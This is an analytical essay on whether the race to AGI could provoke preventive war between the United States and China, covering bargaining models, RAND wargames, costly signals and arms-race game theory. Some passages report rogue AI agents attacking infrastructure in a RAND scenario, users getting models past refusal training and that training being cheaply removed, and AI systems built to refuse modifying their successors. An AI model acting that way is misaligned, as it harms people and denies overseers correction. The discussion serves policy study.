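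Even a monopoly that everyone recognised might not give the leader a 90% chance of victory. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are uncertain and easy to overstate. Armies adapt to their enemies, which would limit even a perfect intelligence's chances of winning easily, and wars between great powers have rarely produced quick, decisive victories. If AGI raised the leader's chance of winning from 50% to only 60%, losing the monopoly would lower that chance by 0.1. With c at 0.1, a loss of that size would still justify war under the model's harsh assumption, but not under the generous one. With c at 0.5 or more, no loss would be large enough to justify war.

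The evidence behind all these arguments, including Burdette and Demelash's own, is thin, because no state has had an AGI monopoly and the atomic monopoly lasted only four years. Specialists disagree widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, as the writers who think preventive conflict most likely. In their account, the other extreme is "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't", an article Burdette wrote with three co-authors for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Some of this disagreement may be about words, since some writers count a secret cyberattack as preventive conflict and others count it as ordinary spying. In a separate paper, RAND does not estimate the probability of an attack but urges strategists to take the incentives seriously both before and after AGI emerges, and even a small chance of war between nuclear powers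 would justify doing so.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race could start a great-power war. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. The same reasoning applies to defending a monopoly by force. If AGI is valuable enough to be worth a war, the rival has just as much reason to resist, and the leading state should not expect it to give in after a few strikes.

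Burdette and Demelash suggest making preventive attacks less attractive by spreading out data centres, protecting them better and building spares, so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would help the United States if it feared an attack by China, but it would not reduce America's temptation to attack, which depends on how well protected Chinese data centres are. A leader that wanted to preserve its monopoly would not want its rival's programme to be better defended.

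Clark concludes from the study that telling politicians how powerful AGI could be may make them more willing to use force, but that keeping them ignorant seems indefensible. The danger is probably greatest when they hear only half the argument. A president who learns that AGI might transform military power, but not that a rival's submarines could still destroy American cities, would overestimate what an attack could achieve.

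## Does uncertainty about AGI make war more likely or less?

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about AGI, and those beliefs could be wrong in either direction. It might start a war to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have gained, or dismiss a real advantage until it was too late to bargain. A disarming strike may be technically unrealistic, as Fearon argues, but Kreps and colleagues conclude from Karl Mueller's chapter in their volume that a state could still use force if it feared its rival was close to being able to launch one.

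Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI that would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A government that might be wrong has a good reason to wait, as long as it expects to learn more before its position gets much worse.

### Doubt and disagreement

In the bargaining model, uncertainty about AGI can prevent war. In the earlier example of evenly matched states, the declining state has a 50% chance of victory, war costs it 0.2 per period and fighting now is worth 3 to it. If AGI is certain to reduce its chance of victory by 0.1, peace is worth at most 2.8, so it fights. If instead there is an 80% chance that AGI changes nothing and a 20% chance that it reduces the state's chance of victory to zero, the average loss is still 0.1, but peace is worth up to about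 3.2, so the state waits. Peace is worth more in this case because the state can't lose more than everything in dispute. If its leaders think subjugation would be worse than that, peace is again worth only 2.8 and the state fights.

Disagreement is more dangerous. Suppose the state that leads in AI expects its rival's chance of victory to fall by 0.02, while the rival expects a fall of 0.06. The leader will think half of the current benefits is enough to keep its rival from fighting, but the rival would need 84%. Both would prefer a deal at 84% to war, yet the leader sees no reason to offer so much. The rival could explain its fears, but the leader might suspect it of exaggerating them to get better terms.

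### Why AI is hard to judge from outside

Two governments could easily reach different conclusions about the same AI programme. Sarah Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't readily inspect. Counting models like missiles would not help much, since a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow.

Data centres are easier to see, but Brundage explains why even an exact map of the world's chips would leave a lot unknown. A country may control a data centre in another country. The same chips can do civilian or military work. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a programme with fewer chips may be further ahead than it looks.

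AI models' test scores are often public, but they are a poor guide to military power. A high score in mathematics or programming shows what a model can do with well-defined problems on a computer, but not whether it could find submarines in noisy data or whether officers would trust it in a crisis. Two countries whose models had the same score could get very different military value from them if only one had connected its model to sensors and trained people to use it.

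### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When one state acts to protect itself, its rivals may feel less safe, especially if they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. They then assume the worst, build up their forces and may decide to strike before they fall behind. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather states got through the period of uncertainty about AGI quickly, because the longer it lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another.

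Kreps's argument depends on governments and rival companies being able to see some of what the others are doing, for example through published tests, the scale of training and data centres' energy use. She also expects AGI to help in crises once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how its sanctions would hurt its own economy. If several countries built such simulators separately but tested them by common rules, their leaders might start from similar estimates of what would happen.

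Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that any AI could predict whether a war will break out in a given year or turn nuclear, because the result depends on too many small interactions that nobody can observe. Kreps's argument requires only that both sides share the same probability estimates, so Fearon's doubt does not refute it, but those estimates might be wrong. She accepts that AGI could reinforce misperceptions if leaders treated its answers as neutral truth, and that a state might gain by hiding its progress while its rival was open. Her historical example also fits her conclusion poorly, because the superpowers still misjudged what the other would do in the Cuban missile crisis, when both had possessed nuclear weapons for 13 years.

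Brundage thinks speed makes the danger worse, and his evidence comes mostly from companies. He wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that companies' improved testing explains some of the difference, but they kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. For instance, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

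Brundage expects competition to have similar effects on armed forces. If both sides automate their responses, their systems could set off a "flash war" by reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene, much as automated trading did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash." He also fears a preventive war, because a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to act on incomplete information. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and their military contacts, but Brundage argues that in an AI race the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Fearon also considers it plausible that shorter timelines would cause more panicked decisions.

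Kreps and Brundage agree on more than their chapter titles suggest. Kreps supports speed only if it comes with transparency, and Brundage wants common safety standards and ways to check that states and companies follow them. They also assume different timescales. Kreps expects a wait of decades, which states could shorten, while Brundage thinks there is hardly enough time to prepare.

Whether faster progress toward AGI makes war less likely depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and the chance of war is 2% each year, for a total of about 33%. Halving the period cuts the total to 18% if the yearly risk stays the same. If the haste doubles the yearly risk, the total is about 33% again, so faster progress is safer only if the yearly risk less than doubles.

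Nobody can measure that risk directly, but some evidence would help. The editors of the volume think much depends on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Researchers could track how much companies publish about training, and how much time outside testers get, as the gap between rivals narrows. If companies disclose less as it narrows, Kreps's condition will fail when it matters most. Governments could compare their old estimates of rivals' AI with what they learned later. Shrinking errors would support Kreps, but if each generation of models brought new errors of the same size, faster progress would only make surprises more frequent. Brundage's case would be stronger with evidence that rushed releases cause crises between states as well as faulty products.

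For now, Brundage's argument seems better supported than Kreps's, though neither has direct evidence about war. Brundage can point to companies cutting corners under competition, while Kreps's argument depends on transparency that would have to last under the same competition.

### How players respond when nobody is sure

Exercises are one of the few ways to watch people with government experience reason about AGI. In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, most players act as an American president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world with politics like today's. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what the president should do. The crisis then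 develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. RAND analysts study notes of the discussion to find the judgements the recommendations depended on.

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Players first saw intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for government support. Predd and colleagues report that players who believed in a first-mover advantage tended to make more aggressive recommendations. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last.

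In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the uncertainty was about who had launched a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, the United States would need China's help at once. They considered these responses incompatible. They also favoured more aggressive measures because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

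In the second half of the game, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had already moved against China would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed. However, players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating compromised data centres.

Recommendations also depended on such judgements in ten exercises about an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026).

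| Scenario | Runs and players | Crisis | What the recommendations depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a crash programme, then an American company claims AGI | Whether being first gives a lasting advantage, and how serious the safety risks are |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | A deadly cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Who was responsible, and whether more attacks would follow |
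| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | An accidental release causes a pandemic, and states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether AI only adds to biological threats or transforms them |

RAND uses games because they suit problems whose structure nobody fully understands. Games can reveal which beliefs push people towards force and what they would want to know in a crisis, but not how likely an attack is. All the players in these games advised the American side, so no opposing team could misread their moves or respond to them. In the Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

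The Two Moonshots results also do not show whether belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive recommendations. Players who already favoured a hard line on China may have found such an advantage easier to believe in. RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups to briefings that differ on how long the advantage would last.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments such as China and the United States. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also found that technology firms in the game stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This fits Brundage's account, although players may have been acting out what they had read about the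 industry.

### What officials seem to believe

The evidence about what real officials believe is mostly second-hand. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a view common among American policymakers and think tanks, that the competition is zero-sum and that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. JPMorganChase, the American bank, thinks the United States is betting that the most advanced AI will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting that widespread adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. The claim about China agrees with Mazarr's account of Chinese experts, but it is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. They might emphasise adoption because American export controls limit their access to the best chips, even if they think AGI would be decisive.

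Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. It also warns of risks that no country can manage alone, and wants China and the United States to hold high-level talks on AI safety. The centre does not speak for the Chinese government, but its position is at least compatible with official policy. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Both governments evidently think AI is important enough to discuss, but the talks do not show whether either expects a decisive advantage from AGI.

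If Chinese leaders really are less convinced than American ones, that may lower the risk of an attack for now. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of great-power conflict unless its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, don't know about the project, or think they can win. The paper calls secrecy unlikely because such a project would be so large. On this argument, Chinese leaders' doubts and their hopes of winning could both help prevent an attack. But they might lose both at once if the United States was already far ahead by the time they were convinced.

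### Why rivals may not trust a warning

The leading state could reduce uncertainty by telling its rival what it has learned, particularly about dangers that threaten both. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, shows how this might fail. Two competing AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger.

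In the model, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race can set their threshold for acting on a risk so high that even compelling warnings produce no joint action. A laboratory can also undermine trust in everything it shares by selecting evidence to exaggerate a danger. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that the sender would warn it 90% of the time if it were. If the rival expects a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no danger, a warning raises its estimate to 50%. If it suspects the sender would try to slow it down by raising a false alarm half the time, its estimate rises only to 17%. Now suppose the rival runs its own experiments, which are eight times as likely to find signs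 of danger if the danger is real as if it is not. If they find such signs, its estimate rises from 17% to 62%.

The problem could be worse between states, because a government that trusted a false warning might lose military power as well as customers. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, an American president who asked China to shut down its networks would have to convince its leaders that the request was not a trick. Letting Chinese researchers repeat the American tests would help, but some tests might also teach them how to build the dangerous system.

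### The risk in convincing leaders

Government advisers face the dilemma that Clark describes, since leaders who believe in AGI's power may be more tempted to attack. How advisers talk about AGI may also matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports an argument that describing AGI development as a race creates mistrust between countries and makes cooperation harder, whether or not it leads a rival to race.

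Leaders can take AGI seriously for different reasons. In Two Moonshots, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks recommended actions that could trade some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. An adviser who explained the shared dangers would probably do less to encourage an attack than one who spoke only of winning.

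Even if nobody briefed leaders on AGI, they would eventually hear about it from an intelligence report on a rival or from a company that wanted government support, as the players in Two Moonshots did. They might then have only weeks to judge claims that specialists have disputed for years.

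## Can the leading state credibly promise not to exploit its advantage?

A government that believes in AGI's power has less reason to attack if it also believes that the leading state will leave it alone. In the bargaining model, a declining state that expects generous terms later will accept a much larger loss of power before it fights. The leading state therefore has a good reason to reassure its rivals, whether or not it is telling the truth.

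Patell and Guest, who work at the AI policy organisations GovAI and IAPS, asked how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under the policy they call restraint, the United States would keep developing AI and might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it would show rivals beforehand that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. It could try to prove that it did not want to trample them, or it could change its own situation so that doing so would not be in its interest or would even be impossible. Much of their reasoning would also apply to China if China took the lead.

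### Why a promise might not last

The power shift problem, as Patell and Guest call it, is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because AI might make the United States far more powerful than it was when it made its promise. The country now depends on trade and allies and has to worry about retaliation, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave without those constraints. Penalties that look large today could also become trivial. A deposit equal to 5% of American output would equal only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times as large.

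Leaders and their aims may also change, which is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's type is its characteristics that others can't observe, in this case how much it would want to exploit its advantage over rivals. Most signalling models assume that a state's type never changes. But an election can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and the same president might become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever had a decisive strategic advantage, so past records offer little evidence of how they would use one.

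The rival does not need to be certain of the leader's intentions, however. In the paper's appendix, a rival that has seen a signal of restraint holds back from attacking as long as:

p ≤ c/V_B

Here p is the chance that the leader turns aggressive and tramples the rival, c is the harm a war would do to the rival, and V_B is the harm being trampled would do to it. If being trampled would do 100 units of harm and a war would do 20, the rival can tolerate a 20% chance of being trampled. If the leader's nuclear weapons would raise the harm from a war to 80, the rival can tolerate an 80% chance. The more a war would harm the rival, the less reassurance it needs.

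### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off, in some cases only if it later backs down. In 1997, Fearon distinguished two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier writers had often confused. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explored how governments and companies could use costly signals to avoid misperceptions about AI.

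| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the final cost depend on its later actions? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would lose its reputation by breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it fights |

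Patell and Guest analyse all four with a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival would most like the leader to show restraint, but would rather fight now than let the leader exploit that advantage later.

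Suppose that gaining the advantage peacefully is worth 10 to a restrained leader and 100 to an aggressive one that intends to exploit it. If the aggressive leader kept its promise not to exploit the advantage, it would get only 10, so it gains 90 by breaking the promise. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

A leader ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is more than 90, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping the promise, and a restrained leader loses nothing by accepting the arrangement. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive leader will promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage, and then break the promise and accept the penalty. In the appendix, where the value of peace is zero, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from exploitation.

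Both kinds of leader would accept a penalty of more than 90 to avoid an attack, so the rival still would not know which kind it faced. It would not need to know, because neither kind would have a reason to exploit its advantage. The penalty would reveal the leader's type only if an aggressive leader preferred immediate war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that the rival would then catch up and threaten it. Such a leader would refuse a large enough penalty, and the rival would learn its type and attack.

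A penalty of this size should also help with the type shift problem. The appendix assumes that any leading state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage, but such a state would still face the same penalty. The arrangement would fail only if the state's new leaders valued dominance much more than anyone had expected when they set the penalty.

It is hard to find a large enough penalty for breaking such a promise. The usual penalty is the loss of reputation at home and abroad. A survey experiment by Takei (2025), which Patell and Guest cite, found that this penalty can make a state's assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Other countries can usually hold a state to its word because it will need their cooperation again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not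 need it. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might rather lead an admiring world than rule a resentful one, but they doubt it would be enough.

Sunk costs fail for a different reason, which is that an aggressive leader would pay more than a restrained one to avoid an attack. Suppose an attack would leave either kind of leader with −20, and the leader can avoid it by paying 5 immediately, whatever it does later. Paying leaves a restrained leader with 5 and an aggressive one with 95, so both would pay, and the payment reveals nothing. A larger payment would be worse, because the restrained leader would pay at most 30 to avoid an attack, while the aggressive one would pay up to 120. Only an aggressive leader would pay 50.

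Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can still reassure each other with costly signals if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. A decisive strategic advantage reverses this condition, because a state that intends to exploit the advantage has the most to gain from being left in peace until it is ready.

Installment costs have the same weakness. An aggressive leader would accept a cost of 1 a year for many years if that kept its rivals from opposing it, and the costs would not change what it wanted to do once it had the advantage. They might also be easier to bear by then.

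Reducible costs are more promising. The leader could hand over a deposit now and get it back only if it kept its promise. As with tying hands, the deposit would have to be worth more than 90 to restrain an aggressive leader, but a leader that broke its promise would lose something it values, however voters or foreign governments reacted. In Quek's experiments, each of the four kinds of signal could improve credibility when its costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Quek's example of bomb shelters is about showing willingness to fight, and states have almost no experience of using reducible costs to show restraint. In Patell and Guest's game, the leader also loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a cautious government would want to be fairly sure of the rival's response before handing one over.

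### Removing the ability to threaten

The most complete reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes it impossible for the leader to exploit its advantage. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or the systems might have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten a rival's survival, even if their operator ordered it.

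Neither version is possible yet. Users can still get AI systems to do things that their developers trained them to refuse. Dangerous abilities may also emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to find and remove them.

Even an effective guarantee would be hard to verify. The rival would have to be confident that every advanced American system it knew of complied and that no secret ones existed, which might require it to track much of the computing power in the United States. Anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests, so a model that passed an inspection might no longer be safe a month later. The United States would also want to limit what inspectors could learn about how its best models worked.

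Inventions with both civilian and military uses are another problem. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still discover a better magnetic sensor for hospitals, which the navy could use to find submarines. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would rule out much useful science.

The guarantee could also fail if an AI system that refused to violate rivals' sovereignty helped to build a successor that did not. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. This would have to work through many generations of AI, and it would deliberately make the systems' behaviour hard to change, so engineers might be unable to correct a dangerous mistake. A government could also use the same method to lock in much worse behaviour.

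### What the United States could start to do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, none of which would be enough alone. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI systems should behave. The United States has already pledged this respect in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government could require audits whenever anyone removed this rule from a model, restrict access to the altered version and make the process for changing the specification public. Getting round these procedures would still be possible, but it would take more effort and involve more people who might object.

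The government could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of caring about sovereignty. Chips built to limit how their owners can use them might keep some dangerous abilities out of AI systems, but could take several years to develop.

Congress could make it harder for a president to exploit an advantage alone. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. But presidents have interpreted these limits narrowly. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" that had to end after 60 days, and the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

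AI could make such laws easier to avoid. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-directed disarming strike might involve no soldiers and finish within an hour. The president might also conduct it as a covert action. In some circumstances, the president can then tell only eight members of Congress, or tell Congress afterwards "in a timely fashion". The White House and Congress have interpreted that phrase differently. Patell and Guest suggest replacing it with a fixed deadline and informing more committees.

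Requiring the agreement of more people seems to be one of the better ideas on the list, because it directly addresses the type shift problem. A newly aggressive president could not act without persuading others, and a rival could see that the law was in place. But a frightened Congress might agree to an attack, and none of the three war powers bills that Patell and Guest discuss became law.

A sudden increase in reassurance could also alarm a rival. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons through special access programmes. Some of these programmes are exempt from the usual reporting to Congress, and the Pentagon briefs only a handful of members on them. Patell and Guest suggest banning this exemption for weapons developed with AI, but they recognise that China might take the new rule as evidence that the United States was close to having such weapons.

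Talks with rivals could help explain these measures. Diplomatic promises are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of intent, but regular meetings would let American officials find out whether the promises were reassuring rivals and renew them as governments changed. Officials could also point to uses of AI that would benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases, because a rival that expects to gain from American progress has more to lose by attacking.

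### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

If war seemed close, governments might consider more drastic ideas, such as escrow. The United States would hand valuable assets to an independent third party and lose them if it exploited its advantage over a rival. Patell and Guest think AI chips would be suitable. A foreign country could house the chips while Americans used them remotely, and could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Because Americans could use the chips without getting them back, there would be no need to set a return date, after which the United States could attack without losing its deposit.

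The deposit might still be too small to matter once AI had made the country richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might also seize the deposit by force. But to keep its chips, it would have to take them before their guardian noticed the attack on the rival, and doing both at once would be harder than attacking the rival alone. The host country would also need protection from others, since Iran has already hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

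Another idea, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Locks on nuclear weapons already prevent unauthorised people from firing them, but an active shield would also have to restrain the country's leaders, who can open those locks. It would need to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the United States could attack with its other weapons. It would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though the Americans could fake one to unlock it and their enemies could disguise a real one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

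The United States could instead arrange for any first strike it launched to trigger an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival that faked evidence of a first strike could disable American defences. A more severe penalty would reassure the rival more but make a false alarm more damaging.

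Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and say the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. They also do not think it is obvious that the country should. The mechanisms might become acceptable if war seemed imminent, but they depend on technology and agreements that would take years to prepare.

### How sure the rival is

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if a rival was confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to exploit it, though it might be feasible with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more optimistic about the situation they consider realistic, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would exploit it.

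The earlier 20% threshold shows why those doubts matter. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to reduce the perceived chance of trampling to 20%. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it. The rival would then hold back even if it saw an 80% chance that an American government with the advantage would trample it. Modest measures might well be enough to keep that perceived chance below 80%.

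But the rival's doubts may not last. If both of its estimates rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of trampling that it would tolerate would fall from 80% to about 25%. Reassurance that worked during the approach to AGI could fail within months of a breakthrough, which is a good reason to start early. However, a rival that expected to catch up eventually would need protection only until it did.

### Is it possible to trust a rival with superintelligence?

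Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. This is one reason they prefer the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build trust deliberately.

Political scientists have had a similar argument about ordinary weapons. Yoder and Haynes (2020) write that offensive realists, who expect states to assume the worst about each other's intentions, consider conflict inevitable even between states that mean no harm. Others believe peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be credible but is not too dangerous to send. The sunk-cost example suggests that the offensive realists are closer to the truth about superintelligence if the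 advantage is certain. But a rival does not need complete trust to keep the peace, especially if the alternative could be nuclear war.

American policy has not made trust easier. Quaranto notes in an article for the University of Notre Dame that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to accelerate "America's military AI dominance". CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* mentions overseas raids and threats to seize land during the first year of President Trump's second term. The online essay *The Hopium Wars* quotes and criticises a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a coalition of democracies should block its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve military superiority. If the United States followed such a plan while promising not to threaten anyone's survival, China would have more reason to doubt the promise.

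### Does reassurance concede too much?

Some Americans think the United States should not offer its adversaries any such reassurance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, believes China is determined to change the international order. The 2026 National Defense Strategy claims that the United States can have a peace on favourable terms that China could also accept, but the institute calls this claim "quite without substance". If the institute is right, China might use any American restraint to catch up.

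Patell and Guest reply that the United States could itself benefit from giving up the ability to overpower its rivals, because a preventive war would be terrible for the country even if it was likely to win. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The British defence institute RUSI quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will keep them safe. Similarly, a rival that expected to be destroyed whatever it did would have little reason to hold back.

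If the fear of preventive war won China one concession, China might ask for others, such as an end to American support for Taiwan. This objection is stronger against broader promises. Patell and Guest want to limit commitments to reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty, but they do not explain how the United States could keep to that limit. A narrower promise not to threaten China's survival would still let the United States compete with China, defend allies and stay ahead in AI.

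Mazarr proposes that the United States and China also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks promises could be a basis for further measures. Such a promise would suit a leading state worried about sabotage. A trailing state that feared subjugation would be giving up one of its few ways to prevent it, and would probably want a promise about its own survival in return.

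## Can rivals slow the race, or make it safer to live through?

When a leading state promises restraint, its rival has to trust that promise and may get nothing else in return. If both states agree to slow down, each gives up its chance to win in exchange for the other doing the same. Such a deal would last only if cheating was unattractive or easy to detect. States that cannot agree to slow down may still be able to reduce the risk of an attack on either side's AI programme.

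### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and racing, which is faster but neglects safety. Neither knows what the other will choose, and one of them will develop AGI first. The winner gets a payoff of A, and the loser, which can still adopt the technology later, gets a smaller payoff of B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either country races, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power war.

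A country whose rival is careful therefore gains this much by racing, before counting the danger:

R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If R is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If c is greater than R, each country does best by holding back as long as its rival does too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and *The Manhattan Trap* calls its version a trust dilemma.

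The table shows what one country receives in each case. For the RAND model, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, which makes R equal to 20. These values are invented. The last column gives the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, interpreted to match its text.

| What the country and its rival do | Abraham and colleagues, c = 10 | Abraham and colleagues, c = 30 | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 10 |
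| The country races alone | 70 | 50 | 2 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| The country alone holds back | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Raising c from 10 to 30 turns the first game into the second. In every column, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. In the RAND model, this is because a single racing country creates the whole danger, so a careful country faces it anyway and also gives up its best chance of winning.

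The two papers disagree more about whether the danger of AGI grows with its value than about game theory. Abraham and colleagues treat danger and value as independent, so a more valuable AGI makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two rise together. A more powerful AI system would give rivals more reason to attack before it was finished, and losing control of it would be worse. The few people who controlled it might also be able to overthrow their own government.

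The argument is persuasive about war and loss of control if leaders believe in those dangers. It is weaker about the threat to liberal democracy. Losing liberal democracy would be a disaster for American citizens, but a president who expected to control the AI might not see it as a loss, and China is not a liberal democracy.

A third possibility, described in the online discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a pause. This happens if the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing and catastrophe seems very unlikely. Deadlock can't happen in the RAND model, where two careful countries are always better off than two racing ones. If both governments did prefer to race, better inspections would not help, because neither would want an agreement.

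### How much trust would restraint need?

In the RAND model, a country in a trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than R/c. With R at 20 and c at 30, that threshold is about 67%. If c were 100, it would be 20%.

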